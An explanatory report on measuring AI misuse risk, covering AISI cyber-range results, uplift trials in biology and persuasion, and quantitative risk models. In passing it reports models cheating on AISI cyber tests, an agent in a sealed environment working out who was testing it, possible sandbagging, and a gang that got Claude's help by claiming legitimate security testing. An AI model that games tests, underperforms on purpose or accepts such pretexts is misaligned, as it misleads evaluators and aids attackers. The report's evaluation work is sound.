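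In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

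Small gains in reliability make a big difference over so many steps. If a model had one chance at each of 32 independent steps, it would need a success rate of about 96.3 per cent on each step to finish 30 per cent of its runs, and about 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. A real model can retry a step, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help to explain how a model can be good at separate puzzles and still rarely complete an attack.

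A second range, Cooling Tower, shows that a failed test does not prove inability. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness in attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Within weeks, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

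The cause of a failure is often unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A misuser who plans well could help with the second problem but perhaps not the first.

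### What ten attempts can establish

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 26 per cent. An assessor who sees ten failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is below about 26 per cent. At that rate, a gang that made ten attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

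When some attempts succeed, the assessor can calculate both an upper and a lower limit on the true success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more would happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Successes | Success rates consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
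|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 78 to 100% |

(The ranges for 0 of 10 and 12 of 12 have a limit on one side only. With the stricter two-sided method, the upper limit for 0 of 10 would be 31 per cent.)

The ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap a lot. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, their nine successes would have split at least this unevenly by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The scores on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence of improvement by themselves, but the improvement is probably real because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower.

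More attempts would make the estimates more precise. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's success rate is below 1 per cent, an assessor would need 299 failures in a row. AISI estimates that a full run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000. That is a lot for one test but very little compared with the cost of training such a model.

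The calculation accounts only for chance variation between runs on one cyber range. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that range, but little evidence of how the model would do on a hospital's network.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones begins with the attacker already inside the network, so it doesn't test how the gang would get in. Its builders also put weaknesses into the network in a sequence leading to the goal. The network has no defensive software or defenders to respond to the attack, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

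These omissions made the range easier than most real targets, which was useful while models kept failing. When Claude Opus 4.6 didn't finish an undefended network, that was some evidence that it would struggle with a defended one. After Mythos Preview finished the range, AISI needed a harder test.

The range may also have understated what the model could do. Each run stopped at 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The success rate of 3 in 10 could therefore be too low for an attacker who lets the model run longer on this network, although it could also be much too high for any attacker on a better-defended network.

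### A harder range

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Its failure on Zero Energy illustrates why success on an easy proxy does not show that a harder attack is feasible.

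Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, plus one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Twelve successes out of twelve put the success rate above about 78 per cent. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. More runs would not have corrected for this, because every run would have had the same advantage. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

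Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no security team watched the network, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on computer security, told organisations not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his view that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He nevertheless thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

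Even with the setup mistake, the result is strong evidence of a large advance since April, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It is much weaker evidence about attacks on a hospital with a good security team, and the range did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Ways the tests go wrong

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. It can then score well from memory even if it can't solve new problems. Contamination makes a high score weaker evidence of ability but doesn't undermine the evidence from a low score, because a model that fails even after seeing the answers is probably weak at the task. To reduce contamination, test designers can keep some questions private, as the MLCommons safety benchmark AILuminate does, or use material that has never been online.

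A model can also pass a test in a way that the test's designers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. How the model cheated matters for an assessment of misuse. Reading an answer file that an assessor left on the machine would not help a gang attack a hospital, but finding an unexpected way round a security control might.

When models solve nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish between strong models. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest puzzles every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each. Weak models can still fail a saturated test, but for the strongest models it gives only a lower bound on ability. New tests may also saturate quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building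 Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Both inferences can be wrong if an assessor counts a bad answer as a success or a good one as a failure. The risk is greatest when another AI model does the grading. Jin and colleagues compared their automatic judge with three human experts. The judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' on refusals, where a high score means safety, and 18.4 points higher on usability, where a high score means danger. The first error made the models look safer than they were, and the second made them look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models.

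The test also counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. For one model, 78.6 per cent of replies were empty, which may reflect filters on the developer's servers more than the model itself. The score is fair for the hosted service, but those filters would not apply to anyone who downloaded the model.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This shows that an agent can discover it is being tested, but not that its results would change if it did.

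If a model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its failures would no longer be evidence of inability. Testers could also overestimate the danger, because a model might attack a network that looks like an exercise but refuse to attack a real one. That matters less for misuse than it seems, since misusers can also pretend that their target is an exercise. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign similarly told Claude that its work was legitimate security testing.

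An assessor can make a test look more like ordinary use and read the records of failed runs for signs that the model held back. Retraining the model on similar tasks, as in elicitation, is a stronger check. Outside assessors who test the model through an ordinary account and see only failures have little basis for ruling out the misuse.

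## Measuring how much the model helps people

A model may answer laboratory questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience, so assessors have to study people to find out what they can do with it. The usual method is an uplift trial, a randomised experiment like those in medicine, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

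### How an uplift trial works

The fraud gang in the earlier example could send few convincing letters to hospital finance offices because its members wrote the language badly. An assessor who wanted to know how much a model would help them could run a trial in five steps:

1. *Choose the actor group.* The assessor recruits 200 people who know business but write the language poorly. Zhang recommends recording such assumptions before the test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans.
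2. *Assign people at random.* A draw decides which 100 get the model and which 100 get only the internet. If people could choose, keen computer users might pick the model, and the assessor would mistake their skill for its help.
3. *Set a safe task.* Each participant writes to an accountant who has agreed to take part, and tries to get a fictional supplier's bank details changed.
4. *Score blind.* The accountants decide without knowing who has the model. They may guess from the style of a letter, but so could a real accountant.
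5. *Compare the groups.*

Suppose 12 per cent succeed without the model (*p₀*) and 30 per cent succeed with it (*p₁*). Then

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀ = 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points

relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀ = 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. But a ratio can mislead when success is rare. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent is fivefold but adds only 4 successes per thousand people, while a rise from 40 to 60 per cent is 1.5-fold and adds 200. A ratio for one task also doesn't translate directly into risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in laboratory work would go with a doubled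 chance of a human-caused outbreak.

If nobody succeeds without the model but someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible. In a small trial, however, an infinite ratio can be weak evidence. If 0 of 76 people succeed without the model and 1 of 76 with it, the ratio depends on a single success, and the true success rate without the model could still be almost 4 per cent. It is safer to report both kinds of uplift, with their margins of error.

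Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend having the model attempt the task alone. If it does as well alone as people do with its help, they may just be passing on its work, and if it does better, their involvement is making the results worse.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks resembled the steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so the participants never carried out a complete project.

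All the participants had four hours of training in using AI models. Then 77 of them were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The two groups' samples were mixed together, and the staff who judged them saw only code numbers.

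The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and the relative uplift was 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people took part in all the steps and anyone who dropped out early is missing from every later one.

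Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks, including pipetting and a measurement task. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

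The models helped much less than automated biology tests had suggested. Those tests use experts' questions, and a novice may also fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell culture looks like.

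### What the null result can exclude

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to find one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where *z₁* depends on how strict the test of significance is and *z₂* on its power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For the usual two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power, (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85. To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial therefore needs

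7.85 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356 ≈ 318 people per group,

or about 320, against about 76 here. The one-sided test and 90 per cent power that Hong and colleagues had planned for would raise the number to about 350. Larger effects are much easier to detect:

| True relative uplift from 6.6% | Success rate with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.9% | 1,090 | 1,800 |
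| 2 | 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 100 | 165 |
| 5 | 33.0% | 32 | 53 |

The researchers had expected far more successes, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The trial still makes a threefold improvement unlikely for these people and tasks, because its interval for relative uplift ends at 2.62. In absolute terms, the results are consistent with anything from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to test whether uplift lies below a limit fixed in advance, instead of reporting only that they found no significant difference. This trial would pass that test with a limit of three but not with a limit of two.

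They also recommend 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their example is a fivefold uplift, for which 53 people per group would be enough. The trial's 76 people per group were therefore enough if the smallest uplift that matters is fivefold, but far too few if it is a doubling.

The trial's design, as well as its sample size, limits what it can show. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial does not show whether a model would help someone set one up. They had eight weeks, could not study at home, and used models without specialist biology software. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, particularly as models and people's skill in using them improve.

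The trial was still informative. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the present risk somewhat. The trial also showed how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

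### Trials with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The mid-2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise and run, and developers launched four leading models while it was under way. One proposal from METR is to run perhaps two such trials a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. That would work only if the developer could tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so it would not work for open-weight models.

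Results from computer-based work are easier to get and look quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). On one set of long virology questions, the model gave no clear benefit.

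Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that models help novices much more with written problems than with physical work, although the studies used different tasks and people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skills to competence. By that definition, a fivefold increase from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent would not count.

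Trials with trained biologists are rarer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one in which biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. Those with a model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable. This is some evidence that recent models help experts plan, but the trial did not test what those experts could do in a laboratory.

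### Creating a plan and improving one

A novice may ask a model for a complete plan, while a more experienced misuser may already have one and want its mistakes corrected. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights measured these two kinds of help separately. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, call them generative and revisionist uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

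Their framework requires assessors to settle three things before the trial: who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack to cover, and how much improvement counts as "material". In their own study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans on paper, and nobody carried any of them out. Most participants planned as an invented lone attacker with $7,500. They worked in three groups:

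| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with the internet only | Revises it with the model |
| B | Writes a plan with the internet only | Does not take part |
| C | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

Generative uplift is the difference between group C's plans and the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the difference between the first and second versions of group A's plans. Experts who did not know which plans were made with the model's help scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. To count as material, either kind of uplift had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

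An unnamed model that Amazon tested before release gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Yet experts rated some of its instruction as equal to an expert's in all four fields, from 19 per cent of cases in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Good instruction therefore did not reliably lead to better plans. Amazon reports that after it added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

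Some of the revisionist uplift may come from the extra time rather than the model. Group A spent a second day revising its work with the model's help, but no group spent a second day revising with only the internet.

Requiring both kinds of uplift guards against false alarms, but it makes real dangers easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues also applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. A model that was excellent at correcting plans but poor at creating them would not meet the standard, although an experienced group might want exactly that kind of help.

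### Predicting uplift from test scores

Since trials take so long, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using old ones to predict the uplift from new models. They would fit an equation of the form

predicted uplift = β₁ × B₁ + β₂ × B₂ + …,

where each *B* is the model's score on an automated test and each *β* shows how much uplift has changed with that score in past trials. Suppose uplift had risen by 0.2 for every ten points on a virology test. If one model had an uplift of 1.4, a new model that scored 20 points higher would have a predicted uplift of 1.8. The developer could then save human trials for spot checks and for models whose prediction crossed a set limit, such as 2.

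Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the equation to data, and little data is available. Their review of published evaluations contains only nine uplift ratios, from five sources and several tasks. The ratios range from 0.94, in a RAND study of attack planning, to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. The ratio can vary even for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial of weapons planning and 1.5 in a later one.

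High scores on biology tests went with a large uplift on computer-based problems but little or none in the laboratory, so the two kinds of work would need separate equations. Saturated tests would be useless as predictors. For now, the method is more useful for deciding which models to test on people first than for declaring a model safe without a trial.

### Measuring persuasion directly

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can observe a harmless version of the whole act, such as talking people into giving money to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

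In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a neutral chat about something else. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Effect of AI |
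|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, on attitudes | 4.7 points | 12.9 points |
| Elite debaters, on attitudes | 8.3 points | 12.9 points |
| Professional canvassers, on attitudes | 6.9 points | 12.8 points |
| Professional canvassers, on donations | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs, and as slowly. The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would help a misuser who does not care about the truth.

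These experiments compare AI with people, rather than people who have AI with people who do not, so they do not measure uplift directly. But a misuser could let the model do all the persuading, so the model's own score is a reasonable minimum for what the two could achieve together. On attitudes, that implies that the less skilled person gains more, with a relative uplift of at least 2.7 for an ordinary person (12.9 ÷ 4.7) and about 1.6 for an elite debater.

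The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters little to a scammer who needs one payment today, but someone trying to change an election might have to keep the conversations going. The participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake, whereas a stranger who receives an unexpected message may not reply.

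### Average novices and the worst case

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether their averages masked a few exceptionally persuasive people. None of their 318 estimates for individual people exceeded the AI's average effect. Biology trials need a similar check for whether the model helps a few people far more than the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of those who might attempt a task are skilled and persistent, and a model raises their chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent. Everyone else succeeds 5 per cent of the time with or without it. The average success rates are

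without the model: 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.1 per cent

with the model: 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.1 per cent.

The average relative uplift is only 1.2, although the model makes the most dangerous people six times as likely to succeed. A trial recruiting from the whole population would need about 8,300 people per group to detect the difference. A group of 76 would have a 22 per cent chance of including none of the skilled people. If the assessor recruited only skilled and persistent people, about 20 per group would probably be enough.

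The laboratory trial gives little evidence of such a group, but it could easily have missed one. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyse, but the margin of error was wide. The trial had also excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

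The model may help experts more than it helps novices, because experts can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can also "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test far more designs than before. But the METR piece warns that trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

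An assessor can learn more about extreme users from the trials that already take place. A trial with two separate groups can't show how much the model helped a particular person, because each participant works either with the model or without it. In a design like Amazon's group A, each participant works first without the model and then with it, so the assessor could look for the largest individual improvements as well as the average. The trial would also need a comparison group that revised its plans without the model.

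It is harder to recruit persistent people than skilled ones, because paid participants stop when the trial ends. The assessor can at least check whether some participants first succeeded in the final weeks. If so, a misuser with a year to spare would probably do better than the participants had by the end of the trial.

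## Estimating the harm

To turn a measure of uplift into an estimate of harm, the assessor needs to know how many people will attempt the misuse and how much damage each success will do.

### Attempts, successes and damage

The assessor makes the same calculation for each group of misusers and then adds the groups together:

expected harm a year = sum over groups of (attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success).

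Suppose novices and skilled groups both try to close hospitals' emergency departments. The figures are invented.

| | Novices | Skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.001% | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.003% | 1.2% |
| Relative uplift | 3 | 1.2 |
| Expected successes a year without the model | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected successes a year with the model | 0.03 | 0.12 |
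| Successes a year that the model adds | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The model triples the novices' chance of success and raises the skilled groups' chance by only a fifth, but in both cases it adds one success every fifty years. The skilled groups may still matter more because each of their successes does more damage. If a novice's success causes 20 hospital-days of closure and a skilled group's causes 100, the model adds 0.4 hospital-days a year through the novices and 2 through the skilled groups.

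The table keeps the number of attempts fixed, but a model may also encourage people to try who otherwise would not have. If the novices made 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the model would add 0.05 successes a year among them instead of 0.02. An uplift trial cannot measure this effect, because every participant has agreed to attempt the task.

Safeguards affect the chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a study of cyberattacks, separates the chance that an attacker gets access to a model's capabilities from the chance that the attack succeeds with that access. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards stop three in four skilled groups from getting useful help. Their average chance of success is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.05 per cent, and the model adds only 0.005 successes a year among these groups. With an open-weight model,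 the chance of access is close to one.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and look for where a safety measure would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this method for general-purpose AI.

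The method had to change because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers. The assessor starts instead from four kinds of "aspect": what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings allow, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor takes each aspect in turn, supposes that it reaches the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay fixed, and asks what harm would become possible. The assessor then traces how that harm would come about and estimates its likelihood and severity.

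The inputs include test results, red-teaming, technical documents, evidence from similar systems already in use, and expert opinion. No formula converts a test score into a probability, so the estimate depends mostly on the assessor's judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues try to constrain that judgement with reference scales and worked examples. They ask assessors to record their reasons and doubts at every step, and to give broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

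Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the likelihood part of the proposal as a product:

chance of the harmful scenario = chance that the capability exists × chance that somebody misuses it if it exists × chance that harm follows if they do.

The bands widen quickly when the assessor multiplies them. If the capability has a 10 to 100 per cent chance of existing, and misuse and harm each have a 1 to 10 per cent chance, the result lies anywhere between 0.001 and 1 per cent, a thousandfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues accept imprecision in return for breadth, and say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question". That is reasonable for finding which dangers deserve closer study, but less helpful when a release depends on one particular misuse.

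### A risk model for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, filled in the basic calculation for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. The researchers measured harm as economic damage in US dollars. For each kind of attack, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails.

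The researchers' baseline assumed that AI gives attackers negligible help. They took its figures from case studies, official statistics and security companies' reports, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty in two automated hacking tests.

Nobody has data linking a test score to, say, the number of ransomware gangs, so this step relied on expert opinion. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then take part in a discussion and a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts.

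Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its estimated range and multiplies the values. The result is a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of late 2025, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimate was even higher for an AI that could solve every task in both tests. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones.

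In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The imaginary experts thought that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers. But at least part of the reduction came from the method, because the experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. These ranges left out some of the rare, very costly attacks, which lowered the average.

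In the small-company scenario, the real and imaginary experts' probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the imaginary experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The real experts expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They were not always reliable either, as one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

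Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders did not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions make the damage look larger. They could not include entirely new kinds of attack, which makes it look smaller. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the gap between real and imaginary experts is a good reason to follow that advice. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful, mainly for showing defenders where to look first. The study's "best AI" is now out of date. Newer models have completed AISI's simulated network attacks, so the higher set of estimates is probably closer to the present.

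### A risk model for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar calculation for epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups might cause. He multiplied six factors: the number of people with suitable education and money, their chance of success in a laboratory, their chance of success outside it, the share who would try, the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He then assumed that a future AI would substantially help with both laboratory work and planning, and that nobody would add safeguards. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. Brackets show 90 per cent ranges.

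| Estimate | Without such an AI | With such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic each year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

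Much of the uncertainty in the columns with and without the AI is about factors common to both, such as how many people would try. A mistake about those factors would raise or lower both figures together, so the ratio between them, about six or seven for the chance of an epidemic, is more reliable than either figure alone. The overlap between the two ranges therefore does not mean that the AI might make no difference.

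The central figures for deaths appear to be medians, but the basic calculation requires averages. The averages would be several times higher because the ranges extend much further up than down.

### Marginal and absolute risk

An estimate of added harm depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Murray and colleagues compared AI with almost no AI, so the increase they reported is the contribution of AI as a whole. A developer deciding whether to release one model usually wants to know its marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk from existing models and other tools. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources when the model is available.

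In their influential paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that research on the dangers of open-weight models had mostly failed to show their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the risk from existing technology. Marginal risk matters because it is the only risk a developer's decision can change. If a gang can already download an equally good model, withholding another one deprives legitimate users of it and hardly affects the gang.

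Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. That is also a reason to consider the total risk, which may turn out to be too high.

One argument for estimating absolute risk is that a hospital has to defend itself against every attack, and it makes no difference to the patients which model the attackers used. A percentage increase also means little without an estimate of the baseline. A 5 per cent rise adds half a day to an expected harm of 10 hospital-days a year, but 500 days to an expected harm of 10,000.

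Considering only marginal risk can also leave no developer responsible for the harm. Suppose two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its model added nothing to what the other had made available, although the two together added a great deal. Comparing a new open-weight model with an existing hosted one can also understate the new model's marginal risk, which would rise if the hosted model's developer later improved its safeguards or withdrew it.

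### Small increases that add up

Wallace and colleagues concede that marginal risk is not enough by itself, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single large step. Suppose that each of ten successive releases raises the expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before:

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63.

If ten successive releases each increase the harm by 5 per cent, the harm ends up 63 per cent higher than it was before the first. The releases may come from ten different companies, each of which compares its model with the latest rival.

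Increases this small are also almost impossible to measure. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 6.6 per cent of the novices completed the core tasks without AI. To detect a 5 per cent relative improvement on that rate with the usual 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 91,000 people in each group. Ten such improvements would compound to 63 per cent, which researchers could detect with about 720 people in each group. A developer that tested each improvement separately could therefore correctly report "no significant increase" ten times while the total rose by 63 per cent.

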